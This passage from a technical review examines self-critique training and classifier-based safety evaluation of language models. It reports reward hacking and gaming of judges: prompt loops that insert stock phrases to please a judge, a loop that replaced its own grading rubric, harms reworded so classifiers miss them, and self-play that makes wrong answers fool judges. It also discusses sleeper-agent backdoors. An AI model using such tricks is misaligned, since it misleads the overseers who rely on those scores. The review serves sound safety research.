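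Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property, meaning one that appears only in larger models, but an experiment on a single small model can't establish that. Zhang's experiment also differed from Anthropic's in starting model, training method and amount of data. The repetition had a more ordinary cause, the emojis.

A follow-up report, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, partly tests that explanation. Zhang had GPT-4o-mini remove emojis and repeated sentences from the revisions and the paired answers, without changing whether an answer complied or refused. Training then ran smoothly, and the share of pairs in which the model favoured the preferred answer rose from 32 to 68 percent. But Zhang had not yet tested the finished model for attack success, helpfulness or repetition, so the report shows that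 training was stable but not that cleaning the data solves the problem. If it does, the small model will have needed help from another model to learn from its own revisions.

### Giving the first answer the same principles

Kamoi and colleagues objected that the first prompt in Constitutional AI never told the model to avoid harm. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because it gives its baseline model the whole constitution before the first answer. In the full method, the model then rates that answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and writes a critique and a revision if any rating is below 3. Any gain over the baseline must therefore come from something other than rules that the first prompt left out.

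A later experiment tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral 7B on 500 prompts from each of two red-team collections. Each collection had its own constitution, with principles that the models were unlikely to have learned in training. One principle was to avoid anthropocentrism, and another was to include a historical parallel from a non-Western context. The larger GPT-4.1 scored every response against every principle, and a 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

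| Constitution | Model | Violations with principles in the prompt | Violations after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

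Violations fell in every case. On the longer constitution, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose only from 4.55 to 4.65, while its violations fell by more than half. A few serious failures barely affect an average, but they matter more for safety than the average does.

These are the clearest results so far for prompted self-critique on questions of value, but they depend heavily on GPT-4.1 as the judge. Bell and colleagues compared its judgments with those of 50 human raters. GPT-4.1 agreed with the raters on whether a response violated a principle 89 percent of the time for one constitution and 81 percent for the other, while the raters agreed with each other 85 and 80 percent of the time. This is reassuring, but agreement can be high simply because violations are rare. If one response in ten breaks a rule, a judge that never reports a violation is right 90 percent of the time.

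The researchers also suspect that the judge favors responses that mention each principle explicitly. A model that has just read a critique about a neglected principle is likely to mention it, whether or not it follows the principle any better. They also did not compare Reflect with independent attempts. On the longer constitution, Reflect used about five times as many tokens as a single answer, and some of the gain might have come from writing several answers and keeping the one with the best self-rating.

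More revision didn't always reduce violations. An adapted version of Self-Refine, which revised more often, cut GPT-4.1 Mini's violations of the longer constitution to 1.4 percent, but used 28 times as many tokens as a single answer. Under a simple constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the model already followed, the violation rate was 0.27 percent for first answers and 0.53 percent after the same method. Both rates are tiny and the difference may be noise, but the result doesn't show that repeated criticism helps a model that already follows its constitution.

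Bell and colleagues also replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in the simple constitution. The responses became more combative, but a manual check showed that the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. Its average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68. A prompted critic evidently has limited power over a model with strong safety training. This is useful when the constitution is bad, but it might also prevent a good constitution from correcting flawed training.

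To see whether the gains would last without the critic, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 of its revised answers to ordinary chatbot requests. With no constitution in the prompt, the trained model scored 4.60 on average, up from 1.68 for the untrained model. The distillation succeeded, but the low starting score is unsurprising because the untrained model had not been told to look for non-Western parallels. Training with DPO on 1,364 pairs of first and revised answers raised the score only to 1.70. Both answers in each pair came from a model that had read the constitution, so they may have differed too little to teach it much. The researchers also used a much lower learning rate for DPO.

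When Bell and colleagues ran the full Reflect procedure on the trained models, the final answers were sometimes worse than the ordinary model's. The researchers suggest that the trained models had learned the outward form of a good answer, including naming the principles, and that their self-ratings then let faulty answers through without a critique. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, distillation improved the first draft but made the critic less useful, so a developer who planned several rounds would start the second round with a worse critic than in the first.

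### Self-critique against harmful training

In all these experiments, training and self-critique pushed the model in the same direction. Kolář (2026) asks in *Emergent Alignment* whether self-critique can protect a model while other training pushes it towards bad behaviour. He relies on emergent misalignment, an effect in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as hacking code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

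During this harmful training, a frozen copy of the original model checks answers against a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. When it finds an unethical answer, the method generates an ethical alternative and uses the two as a DPO pair. The model then learns from both sources at once:

total loss = loss on the coding task + 0.1 × loss on the ethical pairs

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, so the small factor keeps the ethical lessons from crowding out the coding task.

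Kolář tested Qwen3 4B over five training runs per method, using a larger model from the same family to score its answers to 24 harmless questions. The average score was 91 with his method, 87 with Constitutional AI and 85 with no protection. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly, scored 90. Replacing Asimov's laws with other standards, such as what Jesus or a reasonable person would do, made almost no difference.

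Those scores are hard to interpret. Kolář read some of the answers and found that the judge gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with, even when they showed no misalignment by human standards. That deduction is about as large as the difference between the scores for no protection and the best method. A six-point gain could mean fewer harmful answers, or answers the judge agreed with more.

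He also argues that if the original model is ethical, each stronger model trained this way will be ethical too, by induction. This holds only if the critic catches every important fault at every step, and one of his own experiments shows how it can miss them. He applied the method to a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. The critic didn't detect the bad behaviour until the trigger had activated it. After that, the critic recognised the answers as bad and training corrected them.

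That failure comes from the design, because the critic reviews only the answers it is given. The scarf model that writes "pure wool" when a seller mentions last year's sales has the same kind of hidden fault. If no training prompt mentions sales, the critic will not catch the false claim. Constitutional AI and Reflect have this limit too, since both train only on the answers their prompts produce.

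### Returning to safe answers in conversation

A model might also correct itself without being told to criticise its answers. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 597 conversations where 48 master's students tried to make an Italian model, Minerva 7B, misbehave. It counted a recovery whenever a safe reply followed an unsafe one. The study bears on whether good behaviour comes back after a failure, but it isn't evidence about critique-and-revise loops, because the model was not asked to review its answers.

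Two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the replies. The smaller version flagged unsafe replies in 202 conversations, 87 of which included at least one recovery. The larger version flagged 193 conversations, 66 of them with a recovery. A recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the model noticed a mistake, because the student may have asked something harmless next. Students also tended to change tasks once an attack had worked, so few conversations show how the model behaved under continued pressure.

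The organisers had separately recorded whether each attack succeeded. The smaller classifier agreed with them 77 percent of the time and the larger one 70 percent. If those percentages cover the same 597 conversations, the organisers counted only about 74 of the 202 conversations that the smaller classifier labelled unsafe as successful attacks. Some of the disagreement arises because a conversation can contain an unsafe reply without giving the attacker what they wanted.

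The choice of classifier also changed how stable the recoveries appeared. After recovering, the model stayed safe for an average of 3.7 turns according to the smaller version and 2.3 according to the larger. For hateful content, the averages were 5.8 and 2.3 turns, although both classifiers were applied to the same conversations.

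## What a better score from a fixed classifier shows

Suppose a safety classifier flags 410 of an assistant's 1,000 test answers as harmful before a self-critique loop and 98 after it. The classifier's weights stayed the same, so the developers judged both versions by the same standard. What the drop shows about the assistant's safety depends on what else they used the classifier for and which harmful answers it misses.

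### Reward, filter or test

A classifier can serve as a training reward, a filter for training data or a final test. When it supplies the reward, reinforcement learning makes the answers it scores highly more probable. When it filters data, the model learns to imitate the answers that pass. In a final test, it scores the finished model, and that score isn't used for training.

A better score from a fixed classifier is independent evidence of improvement only if the classifier was used solely for the final test. If a classifier misses a false claim such as "pure wool", using it as a reward or filter teaches the model to make that claim. The same classifier then misses the claim again when it is used to test the model.

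Even a final test stops being independent once developers use it to make decisions. Suppose they build ten versions of a model, each of which gives harmful answers to 10 percent of prompts. They test each version on 500 prompts with a perfect judge and keep the one with the best result. By chance alone, that version will have a measured rate of about 8 percent on average, although it is no safer than the others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes how information from a test leaks into development in this way, through the choice among saved versions and through analysts' repeated decisions.

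*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on loops that automatically rewrite prompts, gives an example. One loop tuned a code-quality judge's instructions on 15 software directories until 80 percent of its ratings exactly matched the human ones. On the full set of 54 directories, 51.9 percent of its ratings matched the reference ratings. If the 15 were part of the 54, the rate on the other 39 was about 41 percent. A model had supplied the reference ratings for those 39, so agreement with people could have been higher or lower.

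Testing on prompts withheld from the loop can reveal that it has memorised the others. It doesn't replace a new judge, because it can't expose a trick that earns a pass from the same judge every time. In another of Wahi's loops, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 cases that the loop could use and by 10.5 points on 19 that it couldn't. Wahi takes this as real evidence of generalisation, but the second gain amounts to two cases, and the same evaluation setup produced both figures.

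### Two models with the same score

In the opening example, the classifier catches open harm well and subtle harm poorly. The table shows how often it flags each kind of answer and gives two possible outcomes of the loop.

| | Openly harmful | Subtly harmful | Harmless | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag | 95% | 20% | 2% | |
| Before the loop | 400 | 100 | 500 | 410 |
| After a thorough loop | 80 | 20 | 900 | 98 |
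| After a cosmetic loop | 20 | 330 | 650 | 98 |

The thorough loop repairs four-fifths of both the openly and the subtly harmful answers. The classifier then flags 76 openly harmful answers, 4 subtly harmful ones and 18 harmless ones, for a total of 98. The cosmetic loop could repair 150 openly harmful answers and reword another 230 so that their harm became subtle. The classifier would then flag 19 openly harmful answers, 66 subtly harmful ones and 13 harmless ones, which is also 98. The thorough loop reduces the share of harmful answers from 50 percent to 10 percent, but the cosmetic loop reduces it only to 35 percent.

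Many other mixtures of open and subtle harms would also produce 98 flags. They range from about 84 open harms and no subtle ones to about 433 subtle harms and no open ones. So if the error rates in the table are right, between 8 and 43 percent of the answers are now harmful. That is down from 50 percent, an improvement of anywhere from 7 to 42 percentage points.

Statisticians have a standard correction for an imperfect test:

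true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Before the loop, the classifier caught 400 of the 500 harmful answers, or 80 percent. Applying that rate to the new score gives an estimated harmful share of (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 10 percent. This estimate is right for the thorough loop but far too low for the cosmetic one, after which the classifier catches only 85 of 350 harmful answers, or 24 percent. Its error rate on each kind of harm is the same as before, but its overall catch rate fell because the loop changed the mix of harms.

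People can tell the two outcomes apart by reading a random sample of the answers the classifier did not flag. Of the 902 unflagged answers, 20 are harmful after the thorough loop and 265 after the cosmetic one. A sample of 50 would contain about one harmful answer in the first case and about 15 in the second.

Having people count the false alarms among the flagged answers would be misleading. Of the 98 flagged answers, 80 were harmful after the thorough loop and 85 after the cosmetic one, so the classifier would look slightly more accurate after the cosmetic loop, even though that result is worse. A second classifier can help if it is better at catching subtle harm, but it would add little if it had the same weakness. For example, a classifier that catches 70 percent of both obvious and subtle harm and flags 5 percent of harmless answers would flag 115 answers after the thorough loop and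 about 278 after the cosmetic one.

### Overoptimisation

Training against a classifier makes cosmetic improvement more likely, because the answers the classifier wrongly approves are among those with the best scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to reducing complicated human aims to a simple score.

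*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which the proxy score rises while the true score falls. This is the severe form of reward hacking; in a milder form, the true score stays the same as the proxy rises.

A calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows how it develops. An imaginary model can give five answers. The judge is nearly right about the three most common but overrates the two rarest. The rarest of all has a probability of 0.5 percent and a true value of 0.1, yet the judge gives it a perfect 1. The best answer has a probability of 16 percent and a true value of 0.9, and the judge gives it 0.8. Suppose the model writes several drafts and the judge keeps its favourite. Wahi's figures then give these averages:

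| Drafts | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight drafts usually include the best answer and rarely include the worst of the overrated ones. With 4,096 drafts, that overrated answer almost always appears and gets the judge's highest score. If researchers had checked the judge on ordinary answers, they would have seen this error only once in 200 answers.

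Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in GPT-3 models. Tracking the true objective with human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its judgments on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller proxy models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the best of n drafts. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

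With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty β used elsewhere. For best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is stronger support than a good fit to known data.

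Simple random errors in the judge can't explain the fall. Suppose the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and vary as much as the true differences between answers. Answers that score two points above the mean would then have true scores averaging one point above it. The true score would rise half as fast as the proxy, but it would keep rising. A fall means the errors follow some other pattern. They may get worse as the policy moves towards unfamiliar answers. For example, a judge that learned from short answers that longer is better may then reward rambling. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this sort to be the main cause of the fall.

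A KL penalty did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also considers retraining the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, k such updates raise the final gold score by β × d × ln k. A loop that uses one frozen classifier gets none of this benefit, however many rounds it runs.

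The gold model was only another model, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between its preferences and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that don't use a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to their results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

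### Proxy errors and a weak penalty

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a judge's errors affect a policy that training has fitted perfectly to the judge's scores. That policy follows the exponential rule from earlier, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the judge overrates an answer by some amount, the rule multiplies that answer's weight by exp(amount/β). Overrating an answer by half a point multiplies its weight by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 0.1.

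They conclude that the damage from proxy errors grows as the penalty weakens. The scarf model, which starts at 60 percent accuracy, shows when this holds. The earlier calculations used a perfect judge, which scores an accurate description one point higher than a false one, and a misled judge, which scores the false description half a point higher. The table adds a timid judge, which scores the accurate description only half a point higher.

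| Penalty β | Accuracy with perfect judge | With timid judge | With misled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 80% | 36% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 1% |

Weakening the penalty does severe damage with the misled judge. With the timid judge, the loss grows a little and then almost disappears, because this judge still ranks the answers correctly. So a weak penalty does lasting damage when the judge's errors change which answers rank highest, but it may do little harm when the errors leave the ranking intact.

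Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the result's shortfall from the ideal roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. The paper leaves systematic bias to later work, but that case is more worrying for self-critique, because if every judge scores "pure wool" higher, the average score will be higher too.

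The paper's mathematics also implies that the true gain from training equals a covariance over the *old* model's answers, the same kind of quantity as the generation-verification gap. In principle, developers could therefore estimate whether training would help before doing any, by having people rate a sample of existing answers and comparing the ratings with the classifier's scores. The paper's estimates typically settled with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, which a program can score easily but would be a lot for people to read. Weak penalties need more answers, because the result then depends heavily on a few rare ones.

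### Stock phrases that please a judge

Reward hacking also happens in working systems that don't change the model's weights. In the contract-review work Wahi describes, a language-model judge compared an agent's explanation of each faulty clause with a human reviewer's. A second model repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the score. The new instructions made the agent open every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

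Neither pass rate is a good measure of the explanations' quality. Wahi mentions a correct explanation that failed because it lacked an expected phrase, so the first rate may have been too low, and the second may have been too high. The evidence is also limited to single runs by one engineer. No single set of fewer than 65 cases can produce both percentages, so the number of graded explanations may have changed along with the instructions. The precision figure reveals the trick because it came from a separate comparison with the human reviewers' decisions.

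Another of these loops improved a measurement by breaking the judge. It was supposed to bring the code-quality judge closer to the reference ratings on a five-point scale, but it replaced the entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software filled in a 3 every time without warning. The judge had been giving too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop kept the broken version until a person noticed. Developers who want a fixed measure therefore have to check the code around the judge too.

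*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares hacking through prompts, through weights, and through selection among drafts. All three can exploit the same error, but they differ in how easily people can find and undo the result. Anyone can read a prompt and delete the stock passage, and replacing the judge is enough to undo selection, but a habit in the weights is much harder to locate.

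Limiting the size of a change doesn't guarantee safety either. In a variant of the five-answer example, the judge overrates a worthless answer that the policy already gives most often, so a small change to the policy is enough to make its answers much worse. A tightly limited method, used here to stand in for prompt changes, lowers the true average from 0.31 to 0.04 while the judge's score reaches 0.87. The probabilities are invented, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

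### When the style changes

Self-critique often changes an answer's tone and layout, which can affect a classifier's score even if the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in different styles. When people relabelled the rewritten answers, their labels matched the original labels at least 99 percent of the time.

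The classifier from HarmBench flagged 55 of the original answers but only 39 of the same answers retold as stories. It missed 6 of the 50 harmful originals and 18 of their story versions. A model that started answering in stories would therefore score as much safer on this classifier without being any safer. WildGuard, another classifier, missed one harmful original and six harmful stories. Llama Guard 3 instead raised slightly more false alarms on the stories. Putting the answers in bullet points made all four classifiers in the study a little more accurate.

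Newer judges can be less sensitive to style. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 replies without changing the replies. Additions that changed only the tone reversed 2.1 percent of the most sensitive language-model judge's correct verdicts, and at most 0.6 percent for most of the others. Additions that also made a new claim had a much larger effect on a few judges. For the worst affected, a grading prompt limited to the harmful content cut the largest effect about tenfold. Sensitivity to style is therefore partly a design fault that developers can fix.

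The judges still disagreed. All eight gave the same verdict on only 55.5 percent of the unaltered replies, although one was a crude keyword matcher. For six of the seven language-model judges, the model ranked safest of the four also changed in 15 to 61 percent of random resamples of the replies. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their set of replies can't support a reliable safety ranking.

Tests like these cover a handful of changes researchers chose in advance. A training loop tries many more and reinforces whatever scores well, so a weakness that affects 2 percent of verdicts in a test could affect far more of a trained model's answers. Training also changes the model somewhat, which could make the judge less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers to adversarial attacks and found that those validated on one model's answers did worse on other models' answers,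 often coming close to random guessing. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem. Attacks are a hard test, and ordinary revisions should shift the answers less, but a judge's accuracy before training is only a rough guide to its accuracy afterwards.

### A classifier that had done its work

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, give the best-documented case of a real improvement that went further than its measure could track. They tried to stop a model with 1.4 billion parameters from writing toxic text, meaning language so rude or unreasonable that it might make someone leave a discussion. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier for online comments.

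One of their methods also used Perspective to filter the training data. The strictest version kept only the 22 percent of documents that scored 0.05 or lower. Another method screened the model's outputs, and the researchers used a different classifier for this so that Perspective would not be both the filter and the test.

They gave the model non-toxic prompts and asked for 25 continuations of each. Without treatment, at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 44 percent of the prompts. Strict data filtering reduced this to 17 percent, output screening to 5 percent, and the two together to 1 percent. Human raters also found less toxicity after treatment, and their average ratings fell roughly as much as the classifier's.

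But people found that, after strong treatment, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false alarms. Some of this shift toward false alarms would happen even if the classifier's error rates never changed. In the earlier example, false alarms make up 10 of 410 flags before the loop and 18 of 98 after the thorough one. If the loop removed all harm, the classifier would still flag 20 of the 1,000 harmless answers. A growing share of false alarms can therefore be a sign of success, but it also means that the score can soon improve only if the model stops writing some of the harmless things that the classifier flags.

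In the toxicity study, that would have meant writing less about gay people. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 percent of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. Filtering had already made the model about as poor at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about women than for text about men, and more for African-American English than for white-aligned English, the study's comparison dialect. A toxicity score doesn't measure any of this. Welbl and colleagues doubted that pushing the score lower would make the text any less toxic to people.

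### When the gain is good evidence

If developers changed the classifier after every round, they couldn't tell whether the model or the classifier had moved the score. A fixed classifier applies the same standard to every run, is inexpensive to run, and lets anyone with a copy repeat the test. It is therefore useful for comparing versions, provided that they all had the same exposure to it. A model trained with the classifier as a reward has an advantage over one that wasn't.

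A gain on a fixed classifier is also evidence of real improvement when the classifier's errors are known and stable. In the opening example, the standard correction gives the correct figure of 10 percent as long as the classifier still detects about 80 percent of the harm. The evidence is stronger if the developers did not use the classifier in training and consulted it only once.

The amount of optimisation matters too. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy and gold scores rose together at first, so a moderate gain after light training is more trustworthy than a near-perfect score after heavy training. Bai and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2022 about high preference-model scores.

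Developers can check whether the classifier's errors have stayed stable by having people read 50 unflagged answers after each round. A sample taken before the loop would contain about 8 harmful answers. If the next sample contains only one, the falling flag count reflects a safer model. If it contains 15, the loop has been turning harms the classifier catches into harms it misses.

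## What happens when the model judges its own work

A fixed classifier usually comes from outside the loop, but in self-critique the judge is often the model that wrote the answer. Whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to approve it. Suppose the scarf model can distinguish acrylic from wool but habitually writes "pure wool" in its descriptions. A critic prompt can catch this error. If the model classifies acrylic as a kind of wool, it will find nothing wrong with the description however often it checks.

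Suppose a model gets one answer in five wrong and then reviews its own answers. If it overlooks one error in five, for reasons unrelated to what caused the errors, 4 percent of all answers are wrong but approved. If the same false beliefs cause both the errors and the oversights, it overlooks every error, and 20 percent of all answers are wrong but approved.

### Two rounds with a shared preference

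Training makes matters worse when the judge prefers the bad answers. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are safe, 30 percent are subtly harmful and 10 percent are openly harmful. The subtly harmful ones give bad advice in a calm, expert tone, which the model likes both as author and as judge. It scores safe answers 0.8, subtly harmful ones 0.9 and openly harmful ones 0.1. The exponential update from earlier, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), gives these results:

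| Round | Safe | Subtly harmful | Openly harmful | Judge's mean score | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 40% |
| 1 | 42% | 58% | under 0.01% | 0.86 | 58% |
| 2 | 21% | 79% | under 0.01% | 0.88 | 79% |

Openly harmful answers almost disappear in the first round, so a developer who checks only for obvious failures would be pleased. But each round also multiplies the odds of a subtly harmful answer relative to a safe one by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.72.

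A judge that couldn't distinguish subtly harmful answers from safe ones would do less damage. If it scored both 0.8, total harm would fall to 33 percent after one round and stay there. But scoring subtly harmful answers just 0.03 higher than safe ones is enough to leave total harm slightly above its original 40 percent after one round.

Slower training can hide the problem for a while. With β = 1, total harm dips to 39 percent after the first round because open harm falls faster than subtle harm grows. Someone who checked the model only then would find a small improvement, but total harm passes 40 percent in the third round and reaches 58 percent in the tenth.

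### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

The example assumes that author and judge share a weakness. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested something close to this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. When Gemini 3 Flash tried to improve the answers, it removed the planted error 86.3 percent of the time on its own and 95.6 percent with simulated user feedback.

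In the next test, Gemini compared pairs of revisions by a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, where only one revision in each pair had removed the error. Gemini picked the right one 87.7 percent of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2 percent of the time on questions where it had needed feedback. So it judged less accurately on the questions it had more trouble fixing, though still well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of the difference may come from questions that are hard for any model to fix or judge.

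Don-Yehiya and colleagues report a more dramatic figure for real conversations, where a stronger judge preferred the corrected answer in only 34 percent of cases for Gemini's revisions. This figure deserves less weight because another model decided which answers counted as corrected, and its decisions matched human checks poorly for the real conversations, though well for the planted errors.

Different models can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

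Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that such results, which researchers often call self-preference, can arise because a judge votes unreliably on questions it can't answer. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, it isn't favouring itself. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, unreliable voting accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. Some bias remained, and on one set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B still gave its own inferior answers 22.9 points more support than comparable answers from other models.

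*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges. Bias returned when labels identified the judge's own choices. But in medical evaluations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding the authors' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias.

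Training a model on its own verdicts will reinforce any wrong answer it approves, whether it approved the answer because it favours its own work or because it couldn't tell the answer was wrong. The dispute therefore matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since hiding who wrote an answer doesn't help a judge that can't tell whether the answer is correct.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) also provides evidence against a general blind spot. Three models judged the same answers, which were supposed to follow supplied documents. Judges caught errors in their own model's answers only 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges did, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. However, the researchers had induced these errors, and the judges could compare each answer with its source. Such errors are more like the scarf model's habit of writing "pure wool"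 than a false belief about acrylic.

### Five rounds of essay editing

In the best-known experiment on a model that judges its own revisions, Pan, He and colleagues (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, July 2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model played both author and judge under different prompts. The judge gave written advice and scores from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and the author then rewrote the essay. They repeated this cycle five times, and ran the whole experiment once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4.

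The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each received one or three earlier rounds of the conversation, which made four settings. There were 92 series of essays per model. Three human raters scored every version using the judge's criteria, and no rater saw two versions from the same series. A separate copy of the model, called the offline judge, scored each essay without access to the conversation, and its scores did not affect the editing.

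GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays roughly matched the human ratings, but its scores for its own revisions rose well above them, and the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, the human ratings levelled off after one revision or declined towards the end.

In one published example, GPT-3.5 added two sentences to the end of an essay about leading a school choral speaking team, explaining that the experience had shaped the writer's understanding of leadership. The judge praised the deeper reflection and raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round, GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7.

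GPT-4 also scored its revisions higher than human raters did, but by a smaller margin, and the human ratings rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but results from two models, both now long superseded, are not enough to establish that.

The offline judge is the most informative part of the experiment because its scores stayed close to the human ones, even though it was the same model, GPT-3.5. The online scores diverged from human ratings when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different amounts of the conversation, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the experiment used too few essays to show that it had disappeared.

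Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge take the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This doesn't fit their offline result well, because a copy with the same weights should have taken the same shortcuts. Their data better support the shared conversation as the cause.

### Training that makes errors more convincing

Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, went further and trained the model on its own verdicts. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each school-level mathematics problem and judged each answer without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to detect. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key that was not used in training.

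After two rounds of this self-play, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The widening gap therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts.

The new errors also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training:

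| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the author itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before, neatly set out and wrong in their arithmetic. Padding can't explain their success.

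Training against the three-model panel instead of a single judge did not help. The model learned to satisfy the whole panel, and the share of its wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that judges from different providers may still fail together.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both author and judge. Inflation appeared in three of five runs, so this kind of training can lead to reward hacking but doesn't always.

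### Context, weights or persuasiveness

The results of the essay and mathematics experiments seem to have different causes. In the mathematics experiment, the judge saw only a problem and an answer, so no shared conversation could have misled it. Shared weights can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama and Gemma also accepted more wrong answers after the training. The simplest explanation is that self-play found errors that look right to language models in general. Some of the errors may have been especially convincing to the Qwen models, because Llama's acceptance rate rose by only 9 points, compared with 26 for the model that wrote the answers. Gemma's smaller rise is weaker evidence of this, because Gemma already accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers and had little room to get worse.

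Keeping the work and its review in the same conversation can still be enough to bias the review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, presented either in a new conversation for review or as the model's own earlier turn. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own turn.

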